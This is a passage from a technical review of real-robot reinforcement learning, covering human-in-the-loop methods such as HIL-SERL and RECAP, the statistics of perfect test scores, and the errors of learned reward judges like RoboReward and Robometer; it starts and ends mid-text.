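| Hand over object (two arms) | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | – | – |
| Flip object in pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

The last two tasks, Jenga and flipping, are exceptions to the equal-data comparison because a person can hardly correct such quick movements. The imitation policies trained on 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for flipping, more than HIL-SERL received. For Jenga, a person scored each attempt instead of the classifier.

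On average, imitation succeeded half as often as HIL-SERL and took 1.8 times as long. Imitation cannot detect when a person's movement was slow or clumsy. HIL-SERL can, because it compares outcomes and discounts later rewards, which favours faster routes. In the memory-card task, its attempts gradually formed a funnel, spread out at the start and narrow near the slot, while the imitation policy's paths stayed more scattered. Near the slot, small changes to an action greatly changed its estimated value, so HIL-SERL's policy had learned where it needed to be precise.

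Human demonstrations and corrections both mattered. Without either, the same algorithm scored zero on the memory card, the dashboard and the flip. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48 percent of the time on the card and 100 percent on the flip, but never fitted the dashboard. Methods that kept the policy close to the demonstrations also had trouble. One, which mixes an imitation policy with a learned one, succeeded 75 percent of the time on the card and never on the dashboard.

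The policies adjusted to some disturbances. When someone moved the motherboard during an insertion, the arm followed it, and when someone forced a gripper open, the arm picked the part up again. These were demonstrations rather than measured tests, and Luo and colleagues did not try the policies in unstructured surroundings. The memory-card policy trained from starting positions that varied by 4 cm, so its perfect score applies to one carefully arranged workbench.

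### Protecting the hardware

An untrained policy issues nearly random commands, so something has to stop them from breaking the arm or the motherboard. The SERL paper describes the difficulty of choosing how firmly the arm should follow orders: a stiff arm may bend fragile pins, but a soft one is slow to move a part into position. In HIL-SERL, the policy only sets a target for the gripper. A controller beneath it runs 1,000 times a second and pulls the gripper towards that target as if through a spring and a shock absorber:

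F = kₚe + k_d ė

Here e is the distance from the gripper to its target, ė is how fast that distance is changing, kₚ is the stiffness of the spring and k_d is the damping. (The full formula also has terms for intended extra force and the arm's own motion.)

If the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, the card is resting on the motherboard, and the policy sets a target 5 cm below the surface, the spring would press with 100 newtons. A softer spring would press less but position the card less accurately. HIL-SERL keeps the stiff spring and caps e. A cap of 5 mm limits the spring's force to 10 newtons, however deep the target is. Because the cap acts inside the fast loop, it avoids the delay that let forces overshoot in Johannsmeier and Narang's experiment.

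The guarantee is weaker for a sudden knock. The limit on the total force is kₚΔ + 2k_dΔf, where Δ is the cap and f is the number of control cycles per second. The second term allows for an error that swings from one extreme to the other within a single cycle. Because f is 1,000, this term can be much larger than the first.

Software limits also keep the gripper within a small space. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that, in their own SERL-based system, a gripper inserting a USB plug could move 3 cm to either side of its starting point, 16 cm down and 1 cm up, and turn by about half a degree. Finally, the operator can take over when the arm is heading for a state it can't get out of.

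Together these measures keep the arm from ramming the table, moving into nearby equipment or pressing on a jammed part for minutes. They do much less to prevent damage that takes little force. Ten newtons may be harmless to a motherboard but still bend a connector pin, and the spring's force limit doesn't depend on which one the arm is pressing. The position limit applies to the gripper but not the elbow, and the robot can still drop what it holds. The operator can catch only slow mistakes, and a Jenga attempt lasts just two seconds. In the Jenga and flipping tasks, the policy also commands forces directly, without the capped spring.

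The computer started after the robot installed the parts, so the delicate components had survived. This is encouraging, but a record of contact forces during training would better show how close they came to breaking.

### Using less human help, and using it better

HIL-SERL saves robot time by spending an operator's attention. Liu and colleagues tried to replace the operator with rules based on a single demonstration. In their experience, people step in when the arm dithers around one spot, when wrong Q-values keep driving it away from the target, when it nears an obstacle, and when it gets stuck against the object. Their system, AutoSERL, handles these cases in three ways:

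- A window slides along the recorded path as the episode proceeds. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from that part of the path, the system steers it back, provided that the nearest point lies ahead of it.
- If the gripper makes less than 5 mm of progress in 20 steps near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays the recorded movement into contact.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten automatic interventions, the system turns them off.

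AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of the six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL matched this result after 6 to 70 minutes, but trained faster than AutoSERL only on inserting a USB plug. Plain SERL, given 20 demonstrations and the same training time as AutoSERL, succeeded in at most 20 of 50 attempts on any task.

The rules can also hurt performance. Without the replay rule, AutoSERL did worse than plain SERL, because the window sometimes led the arm into positions it could not recover from. On a drawer-opening task, a version that never turned its interventions off peaked and then got worse. When the rules worked, the policy became faster than the demonstration, learning to insert a plug in 54 steps after a demonstration that took 99. But people still scored every attempt, and in the main tests everything started from the same place. A single recording also provides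 little information about how to escape an unfamiliar kind of failure.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep the operator but learn more from each intervention. HIL-SERL stores what the person did. OHP-RL also stores what the policy was about to do, and treats the pair as a preference for the first over the second. An extra loss pulls the policy towards the human action and away from the rejected one:

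L = β(s) × (‖ã − a_human‖ − ‖ã − a_rejected‖)

The weight β depends on the situation. Where a person has intervened, training moves β towards σ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, ã)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the human action has a value of 0.6 and the policy's current choice has a value of 0.2, the target for β is 0.60. Once the policy finds an action with a value of 0.8, the target drops to 0.45, and the person's example has less influence. In the robot's ordinary practice, training pushes β towards zero.

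One of the three tasks, pressing a bell from above, shows why this could matter for safety. A yes-or-no reward gives the robot no reason to avoid approaching from the side, where it may tip the bell over. In the team's tests, a policy trained without the preference term often moved sideways near the bell, while OHP-RL came down from above. The final success rates on this task were 100 percent for OHP-RL and 98 percent for HIL-SERL, but the gap was much larger for pushing a ball (70 and 36 percent) and moving a sandbag (68 and 16 percent).

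### Why HIL-SERL scored lower in later tests

The sharpest contrast with the 2024 results comes from September 2026. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, compared their own method with HIL-SERL and imitation on five tasks, with the same 20 demonstrations for each method:

| Task | Imitation with corrections | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
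| Unscrew bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fit gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and insert plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL trains a separate Q-function on successful human experience, plus failures that the operator has marked as unrecoverable. The method uses this function's values as a reference and stops the main Q-function from rating human-like actions below them. It also lowers the value of whatever the policy did just before an intervention. Within a "fence" around actions similar to those a person has taken, the policy can look for better actions without a penalty for differing from the person. The method pushes the policy back if it goes outside the fence. Removing the reference values cut success at cable routing from 95.0 to 46.7 percent. The fence helped on four tasks, but removing it raised success at fitting the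 gear from 95 to 100 percent.

These additions may explain why ReF-HIL does well, but they can't explain why HIL-SERL went from perfect scores to almost no successes, or why imitation now beat it on every task. Harder tasks explain at most part of the change, because picking up a plug and inserting it closely resembles the USB task that HIL-SERL mastered in 2024.

The equipment also differed. The ReF-HIL team adapted the public HIL-SERL code to a UR5e arm with an admittance controller, which measures contact force and adjusts the arm's position in response. HIL-SERL's original controller turns position errors into forces. The change of controller could easily affect delicate contact, but the type of arm is unlikely to be decisive. Liu and colleagues used a similar UR5 for four of their tasks, and HIL-SERL succeeded in all 50 attempts at each, although the starting positions were fixed and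 a person scored the attempts.

Training time is a more likely cause. ReF-HIL first reached 90 percent success after 18 to 63 minutes, depending on the task. The text of its paper doesn't give comparable times for the other methods. If training stopped for all of them soon after ReF-HIL had learned the task, HIL-SERL practiced for much less than the 2.5 hours it needed for the USB plug. The low scores would then show that HIL-SERL learns more slowly, which is a disadvantage, but not that it can't learn these tasks.

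The operator may also have affected the results. In the ReF-HIL experiments, a person could either make a brief correction or keep control until the task was complete, and ReF-HIL is designed to learn from both. HIL-SERL's developers had warned that frequent long takeovers inflate its Q-values, so the same style of help could work well for ReF-HIL but impair HIL-SERL's learning.

Each of these comparisons also comes from a team testing its own method, which it presumably knows better than its rivals'. The ReF-HIL scores come from three batches of 20 attempts with the same final policy, so their small margins of error don't show how much a second training run would differ. Johannsmeier and Narang's perfect score with a similar method makes it unlikely that the 2024 results were a fluke, but they too had a practised operator. A fairer test would give HIL-SERL 2.5 hours on the plug task, with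 an operator who keeps the corrections short.

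## Improving a large pretrained robot model from trial outcomes: π*0.6

HIL-SERL trains a small network for a single task that usually lasts a few seconds. Another approach starts with a vision-language-action model, which has already learned from recordings of many tasks and robots, and improves it through practice. In _π*0.6_, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, trained robots this way to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. They call their method RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies). A revised version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), appeared at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

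### Why imitation reaches a ceiling

A model that copies human recordings makes small mistakes, such as gripping a cup slightly off centre. Each mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from those in the recordings, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, _π*0.6_ (2025), explains that demonstrations can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but these compounding errors make it very hard to produce one that succeeds every time. Long tasks add to the difficulty. In the 20-choice model, a robot that gets each choice right 97 percent of the time succeeds at the whole task only 54 percent of the time, even without compounding errors.

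Demonstrations also limit speed. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *RL-100* that people who steer a robot remotely see and act with a delay, so they tend to move slowly and cautiously.

Recordings of the robot's own attempts contain the mistakes it makes, but a robot trained to copy those attempts would repeat the mistakes. Copying only the successful attempts would still reproduce their clumsy moments and would discard everything good in the failures. It is also hard to tell which action caused a problem, a difficulty known as credit assignment. If an arm struggles to lock the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) into the machine, the real mistake may have been a bad grip much earlier.

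### From one label to a judgement on each action

After each episode, a person records whether it succeeded. RECAP converts that answer into a reward for every step:

- 0 at the last step of a successful episode
- −C at the last step of a failed episode, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

The return of a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps it took, so faster successes have higher returns, as they did with QT-Opt's smaller step penalty.

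A separate network of 670 million parameters, the value function, takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts the return from that point on. It divides the possible returns into 201 bins and assigns each a probability, and the value is the average over the bins, weighted by probability. The system scales returns so that 0 means immediate success and −1 corresponds to the longest episode of the task. If the longest episode lasts 200 seconds and the bins are evenly spaced, each bin covers about one second, or 50 robot movements.

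The value function learns from the actual returns in the recorded episodes, so its values describe how well the people and earlier policies in the data did on average, rather than how well the current policy would do. HIL-SERL's Q-function instead learns from targets based partly on its own estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could in principle do better, but they found their method simple and very reliable.

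To judge an action, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts that 300 steps remain. Three things might happen in the next second:

| Next 50 steps | Steps expected to remain afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 250 | −50 − 250 + 300 = 0 |
| The robot drops the shirt | 450 | −50 − 450 + 300 = −200 |
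| The robot finds a quicker fold | 200 | −50 − 200 + 300 = +50 |

With only one label per episode, the value function learns to assess each moment, so nobody has to mark when the shirt fell. It has learned from other episodes that a dropped shirt means the task will take longer to finish. Its estimate therefore drops at that moment, which identifies the mistake even if the robot recovers and the episode counts as a success.

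The constant C determines how the robot trades speed against reliability. If C were 10,000, an action that raised the chance of failure by two percentage points would be penalized about as heavily as one that wasted 200 steps.

These judgements depend on the accuracy of the value function. RECAP trains it on the same episodes that it then scores, and *SimPT* (2026) warns that this makes the labels prone to overfitting. A network that has memorized a failed episode might predict failure from the first frame, so its value would not fall when the robot dropped the shirt. In *SimPT*'s correction, the value function scores only episodes it did not train on, and a filter then smooths the predictions. On a real cable-insertion task, the corrected version succeeded in 24 of 25 test scenarios, including all 18 that standard RECAP solved. If the two versions were equally good, there would be a 1 in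 64 chance of the corrected one winning all six scenarios where their results differed.

### Putting the judgement into the instruction

RECAP labels each action positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold. When training on the robot's own attempts, the team usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the data was labeled positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they labeled only about the best 10 percent positive. An ordinary action can therefore be labeled negative.

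The model already takes its instructions as text, so the label is also text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", placed just before the actions in the training data. The model trains on both good and bad actions and learns which go with each label. When the robot is working, its input always contains "Advantage: positive". The value function is not needed then, so RECAP doesn't slow the robot down.

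Suppose the recordings show a robot gripping a shirt in two ways. It used a wide grip 70 percent of the time, and 20 percent of those actions were labeled positive. It used a narrow grip the other 30 percent of the time, and 80 percent of those actions were labeled positive. Positive examples then make up 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 of the data, and the narrow grip accounts for 0.24 of that 0.38. A model that has learned these proportions and is given the positive label as input uses the narrow grip 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 percent, of the time instead of 30 percent.

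Engineers can push this further. Training leaves out the label 30 percent of the time, so the same network also learns how common each action is regardless of quality. Combining the two predictions gives a sharper policy:

new probability of a ∝ π(a) × [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β

The formula gives the 63 percent in the example when β = 1 and 87 percent when β = 2. High values of β can make the robot move too aggressively, so Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold and used values between 1.5 and 2.5 where this helped.

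The formula does little for a third grip that nobody has tried, because that grip starts with almost no probability and multiplying it by a ratio doesn't raise it much. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in the LeHome Challenge, a robotics competition, likewise says that this family of methods only shifts probability towards good actions that the policy already produces. The entry used labels like RECAP's, which worked well for completing the task cleanly at the first try but were less suited to rescuing an attempt that had gone badly wrong.

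### The collect-and-retrain loop

Both networks first train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The policy then trains on demonstrations of the target task, with every action labelled positive, so that it is good enough to practise. After that, the team repeats three steps:

1. The robots attempt the task and a person scores each episode. In some episodes, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes, as in HIL-SERL.
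2. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The system relabels the actions and retrains the policy on them.

In every round, both networks start again from their pretrained versions rather than from the previous round, because the team found that this prevented gradual drift. A round takes an average of about 200 hours on an NVIDIA H100, a high-end graphics processor. The robots needed a modest amount of practice. Espresso needed one round, with 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections. T-shirts and shorts needed two rounds of 300 episodes on four robots, without corrections.

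RECAP changes the policy only between rounds, whereas HIL-SERL changes it while the robot is still practising. RECAP's robots therefore repeat a mistake throughout a round and can only learn from it in the next one, but engineers can test each new policy before they put it on a robot.

### Why the team avoided policy gradients

Policy gradient methods such as PPO are commonly used to improve a policy from advantages. They make actions with positive advantages more probable and the others less so, which requires knowing each action's probability under the policy. But the model generates its movements by flow matching, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts it into a short sequence of joint positions, and there is no simple formula for the probability of the result. PPO is also designed for data from the current policy, and Amin and colleagues wanted to use demonstrations, corrections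 and attempts by older policies as well.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) can use such data. It imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher advantages. The team objected that AWR largely ignores poor actions, whereas RECAP keeps them in training with a negative label.

All three methods trained policies to fold T-shirts and shorts from the same data, and RECAP's policy folded the most per hour. AWR's policy succeeded reasonably often but was slower. PPO remained stable only when the team tightly restricted how much the policy could change, and then it performed poorly. Amin and colleagues argue that the data slightly favoured AWR and PPO because it came from robots that RECAP had already improved. That is debatable for PPO, which was not designed to learn from a fixed collection of mostly old attempts, as it had to here.

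Policy gradients can work for models that turn noise into movements. Lei and colleagues treat every adjustment of the noise as a small random decision with a known probability and apply a PPO-style rule to each one. Their policies are small and learn one task each, so their results don't show which method is better for a model with about five billion parameters. The methods can also be combined, as in the LeHome entry, which used AWR with RECAP's labels.

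### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The main measure was throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which covers both speed and reliability. The comparison is with the same model after pretraining and demonstrations but before any practice:

| Task | Time limit | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Success above 90%; throughput up by 50% |
| Fold button-up shirt | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
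| Make double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
| Fold, label and stack box | 600 s | Throughput doubled in the second round; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The button-up shirt was one of the hardest of 11 kinds of laundry, and the only one of these tasks where the final success rate stayed below 90%. Throughput on the boxes fell in the first round, then rose in the second. Most remaining box failures happened because the robot ran out of time. On T-shirts and shorts, a version that learned from demonstrations and corrections but not from autonomous practice did worse than the full method, so the robot's own attempts helped.

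The team also tried to remove one specific fault. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the starting policy often folded it wrongly, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The paper attributes this entirely to autonomous practice, but the appendix to the 2025 version also lists 658 episodes with human corrections for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the robot could have overcome the fault without them.

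If it could, the result matters for safety because it suggests that engineers can train away a fault once their definition of success rules it out. But they have to notice the fault first. The espresso task counts spilled coffee as a failure, but a scratch on the machine, like the cracked socket in the peg example, would not change the reward.

In the longest demonstrations, according to the papers, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two. Physical Intelligence says the espresso run lasted from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours, and reports totals of 50 items of laundry and 59 boxes for packaging chocolates in a factory. These runs show that the system can keep working without interruption, but not how often it fails, because a robot can spoil one drink and go on to make another.

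*RePO-VLA* (2026) tested the method using an open-source reproduction because no official code or trained model was available at submission. The method seems easy to transfer. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted it for use in shops with GR00T, a robot model with a different internal structure, without having to change GR00T's architecture.

### The work that people still do

RECAP relies on people in three ways. Raters judge each episode on several points, such as the quality of a fold, and these judgements determine the yes-or-no label. People also reset the shirts, boxes and cups for the next attempt. An operator may also correct the robot, and RECAP labels every correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage, so the policy learns even slow or clumsy corrections as good examples. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that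 taking over can disrupt the task. They use corrections for large mistakes and rely on the robot's own practice for speed and fine detail.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) does without corrections during the practice stage. In its experiments, up to 96 robots shared one policy and pooled their attempts. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the attempt ended and searches the fleet's successful episodes for similar moments. It usually picks ten of these moments and trains more often on the actions the robots took in them, so the policy copies actions only from successes.

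On five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 percent of 120 trials on two robots that had not collected any of the data. For packaging a phone, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. But the starting policy had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections, and people still labelled outcomes and reset the objects. Labelling and resetting take more work as the number of robots grows, even if nobody has to steer them.

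### What a perfect score proves

Lei and colleagues reported no failures in 1,000 test trials with RL-100. They train a separate policy for each task, in three stages. The policy first imitates human demonstrations. The system then alternates between gathering attempts and retraining on all the data collected so far, and accepts an update only if a learned model of the task predicts a clear improvement. In the last stage, the policy learns from fresh attempts on the robot. For every task except pushing a T-shaped block, the main reward comes from a person who presses a key when the robot succeeds.

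| Task | Imitation | After retraining | Final policy | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push T-shaped block | 64% | 90% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Bowl at pins | 80% | 88% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Pour | 48% | 92% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Fold towel | 68% | 94% | 50 of 50 | 250 of 250 |
| Unscrew nut | 70% | 94% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Juicing, placing | 88% | 94% | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
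| Juicing, removal | 76% | 86% | 50 of 50 | Not tested |
| Fold box | 48% | 96% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

(The faster version produces each movement in one step instead of ten. The team did not test it on removal, for safety, because it was too sensitive to sudden changes of position in that task.)

A policy with a failure rate of p completes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, we can set this probability to 5 percent:

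(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 50 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A box-folding robot that fails once in 20 attempts would still complete 50 trials without a failure about 8 percent of the time. The 250 towel trials lower the limit to 1.2 percent.

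Applying the rule to all 1,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the average failure rate across that mix of trials, but not on the failure rate of each policy. The trials combine 15 pairings of task and policy version, and almost a third of them involved folding towels.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Fifty attempts in one afternoon share the same lighting and camera position, and often the same object, so they may not reveal a problem that appears the next day. When Lei and colleagues changed surfaces, materials or shapes without retraining, average success fell to about 90 percent.

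The team also put the juicing robot in a shopping mall, where it served customers for about seven hours without failure. By the same reasoning as for trials, if failures occur at random at a steady rate, seven hours without one still allows for up to 3/7 of a failure per hour, or about one every two hours and twenty minutes. The demonstration is valuable because it took place outside the laboratory with ordinary customers, but it was too short to show that the robot could work unattended for a week.

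Very low failure rates take a long time to establish. A team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. RL-100's faster version takes 41 seconds to fold a box, so the test would take more than 34 hours even without counting resets.

Imperfect scores are uncertain as well. In a post about its RoboLab benchmark, the chipmaker NVIDIA calculates that 90 percent success in 70 trials is compatible with a true rate from 80.5 to 95.9 percent. With 1,030 trials, the range narrows to 88.0 to 91.8 percent. Many published comparisons between robot policies use 20 to 50 trials each, too few to separate methods that differ by only a few percentage points. A trial can also count as a success despite unwanted behaviour. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a robot told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin passed even though it also put in an orange.

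### Learning when nearly every attempt succeeds, or fails

Across all tasks, RL-100 raised average success from 67.8 to 91.8 percent with about 45 hours of practice and the accompanying retraining. Removing the remaining failures took nearly 40 more hours. As a policy improves, it fails less often and learns less from each success.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* that a yes-or-no outcome provides little guidance once a robot can do the task, because quick and slow successes receive the same label. RECAP does distinguish them, through its penalty of 1 per step. But they object that it uses a single number for both whether the task can still succeed and how quickly the robot is progressing.

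Their method, HABC, trains a separate predictor for each question. One estimates p, the chance of success, from successful and failed attempts. The other estimates the number of steps remaining and learns only from successes. Each step of a successful attempt then gets a weight in training:

weight = 1 + tanh[(1 − p) × A_v + p × A_e]

A_v measures how much the step improved the odds of success, and A_e measures whether progress was faster or slower than expected. Tanh keeps the weight between 0 and 2. If success is already 95 percent likely and the robot wastes a step, so that A_v is 0 and A_e is −1, the weight is about 0.26, and the policy learns little from that step. If success is only 20 percent likely and a slow movement improves the odds, so that A_v is 1 and A_e is −1, the weight is about 1.54. The more likely success is, the more the robot learns to prioritize speed over improving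 its odds.

HABC also treats corrections differently from RECAP. It applies the outcome only to what the policy did after the last correction, to avoid rewarding mistakes that an operator then fixed. HIL-SERL's developers had warned about this risk.

In tests on three two-armed packing tasks, imitation succeeded 36, 44 and 12 percent of the time. After three rounds of 100 attempts, HABC reached 60, 78 and 22 percent, and further rounds raised these rates to 92, 88 and 38 percent. The last figures come from the best version of each policy, and choosing the best of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the improvement. The experiments also don't show that HABC is better than RECAP, because Fang and colleagues tested RECAP without its text label.

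A yes-or-no outcome is equally unhelpful when nearly every attempt fails. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training large models, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that group. With a success rate of 5 percent and groups of eight, all eight attempts fail 66 percent of the time.

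*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives failed attempts partial credit. A network trained on large amounts of video converts each attempt into a list of numbers, so that similar attempts get similar lists. The system groups the successful attempts and measures how far each failure is from the nearest group. A success scores 1, and a failure scores between 0 and 1, with closer failures scoring higher. For example, a robot that carries a mug to the microwave but drops it at the door should score higher than one that never picks up the mug.

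SRPO raised average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 48.9 to 99.2 percent, starting from a model trained on one demonstration per task. Three systems that used GRPO with yes-or-no rewards reached 96.9 to 98.0 percent, though they started from different models. In direct comparisons, SRPO also learned faster than GRPO, especially on long tasks. On a real arm, Fei and colleagues improved two models on five tasks, but they trained only on attempts they had already recorded.

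SRPO still gives each attempt a single score, so it can rank failures but, unlike RECAP's value function, can't locate the mistake within one. It might also give a high score to an attempt that looks right but misses a small, decisive detail, such as a connector that isn't fully plugged in. It still needs at least one success in each batch for comparison.

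## Automatic judges of success and their errors: RoboReward

A robot that practises alone needs a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded. A person can judge this well (the raters behind π*0.6 could notice a collar that faced the wrong way), but someone has to watch every attempt. A sensor rule, such as the finger check that Levine and colleagues used for grasping, works without an observer, but someone has to devise a new rule for every task. A success classifier like HIL-SERL's also needs new training pictures for each task.

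A vision-language reward model might not need this preparation. It is a large network, already trained on images and text, that takes a video of an attempt and the instruction and returns a score. The same model can therefore judge tasks involving a drawer, a towel or a plug, but nobody knows what mistakes it will make on a task until someone tests it on that task.

### Making failures out of successes

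Such a model has to learn what failure looks like, and most robot recordings come from people demonstrating a task correctly. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, took recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot, and made failures from them in two ways:

- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a success for that instruction. It shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and none if it was to clean the pot.
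- **Cutting the video short.** If the recording stops before the pepper reaches the pot, the original instruction is unfulfilled.

This reverses hindsight experience replay, which turns failures into successes. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the alternatives, a smaller language model wrote the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejected any whose score did not fit the video. RoboReward also includes real failures from RoboArena, a set of robot tests that people had scored. This gave 45,072 training examples and 2,831 human-checked test examples, with no task description appearing in both sets.

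The scores run from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a completed task. Lee and colleagues chose this scale over a yes-or-no answer after an experiment in simulation. Policies learned almost as fast from a network's progress scores as from the simulator's true success signal, but much more slowly from a network's yes-or-no answers.

They then trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with 20 existing ones. The measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score r̂ and the correct score r:

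MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

| Model | Error on all test data | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If the five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The best models clearly did better than that, but were still typically more than half a point out. (The ranking dates from January 2026, and newer general models may do better.)

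GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because it had helped select the artificial failures. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B, the much smaller base model of RoboReward 8B.

Without the artificial failures in its training data, the 4B model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, although its error on RoboArena hardly changed. Training on real failures from one type of robot evidently did little to help it judge failures on other types.

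No model was reliable on every set of tasks, so a low average error is a poor guide to how well a model will judge a particular robot. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks but 1.394 on two-armed towel handling. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models on one set of picking and stacking tasks, at 0.395, but its error was 1.491 when robots pushed objects without grasping them.

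### What a poor judge does to a policy

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, made some scoring errors that a person would catch at once. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that missed the handle and left a drawer shut, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer. It also gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

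When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the first video, its description identified the objects correctly but wrongly included the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. The researchers suggest that the model described what usually happens in such a scene instead of what happened in the video.

They then used different judges to train a real arm on both tasks. The training method, DSRL, leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it, since the noise determines the movement that comes out. Each result is from 20 trials:

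| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The arm, the starting policy and the amount of practice were the same in each case, so the judge probably accounts for most of the difference. In simulation, a judge's accuracy also correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the policies trained with it. There were few trials, however, and the gap between RoboReward and the human judge on the drawer task was only two attempts.

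### Robometer: learning from comparisons

If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it at the last moment, it is hard to put a number on its progress but much easier to tell that the attempt was worse than a successful one. In *ROBOMETER*, presented at Robotics: Science and Systems in July, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to train a reward model on more than a million recordings, including many failures that nobody had scored.

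During training, the model sees two videos and one instruction, and predicts which attempt did better. Some pairs set a success against a failure at the same task. Others set the right task against a different one, or a normal video against a version in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The loss for each comparison is

L_pref = −log(probability given to the better attempt)

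so it is small when the model confidently picks the better one. Two further losses train the model to estimate progress and detect success in every frame. For a successful demonstration, the progress target simply rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Once trained, the model needs only one video to produce a reward.

Liang and colleagues tested how well models ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. A version of Robometer trained only to estimate progress on successful recordings scored 0.31. Adding comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

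On a real arm, about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer raised success at putting a bowl on a table from 20 to 85 percent. With RoboReward 4B, success reached 55 percent. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, although training on altered instructions should have taught it the difference. Because a top score also ended the attempt, the robot received a reward for the mistake and had no chance to correct it.

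### How rare success magnifies the errors

Even an accurate judge can give many wrong rewards to a beginner. Suppose it accepts 98 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures. If the robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards 98 real successes and 45 of the 900 failures, so 31 percent of the rewards are wrong. The proportion depends heavily on how often the robot succeeds:

| Real successes in 1,000 attempts | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Rewards that are wrong |
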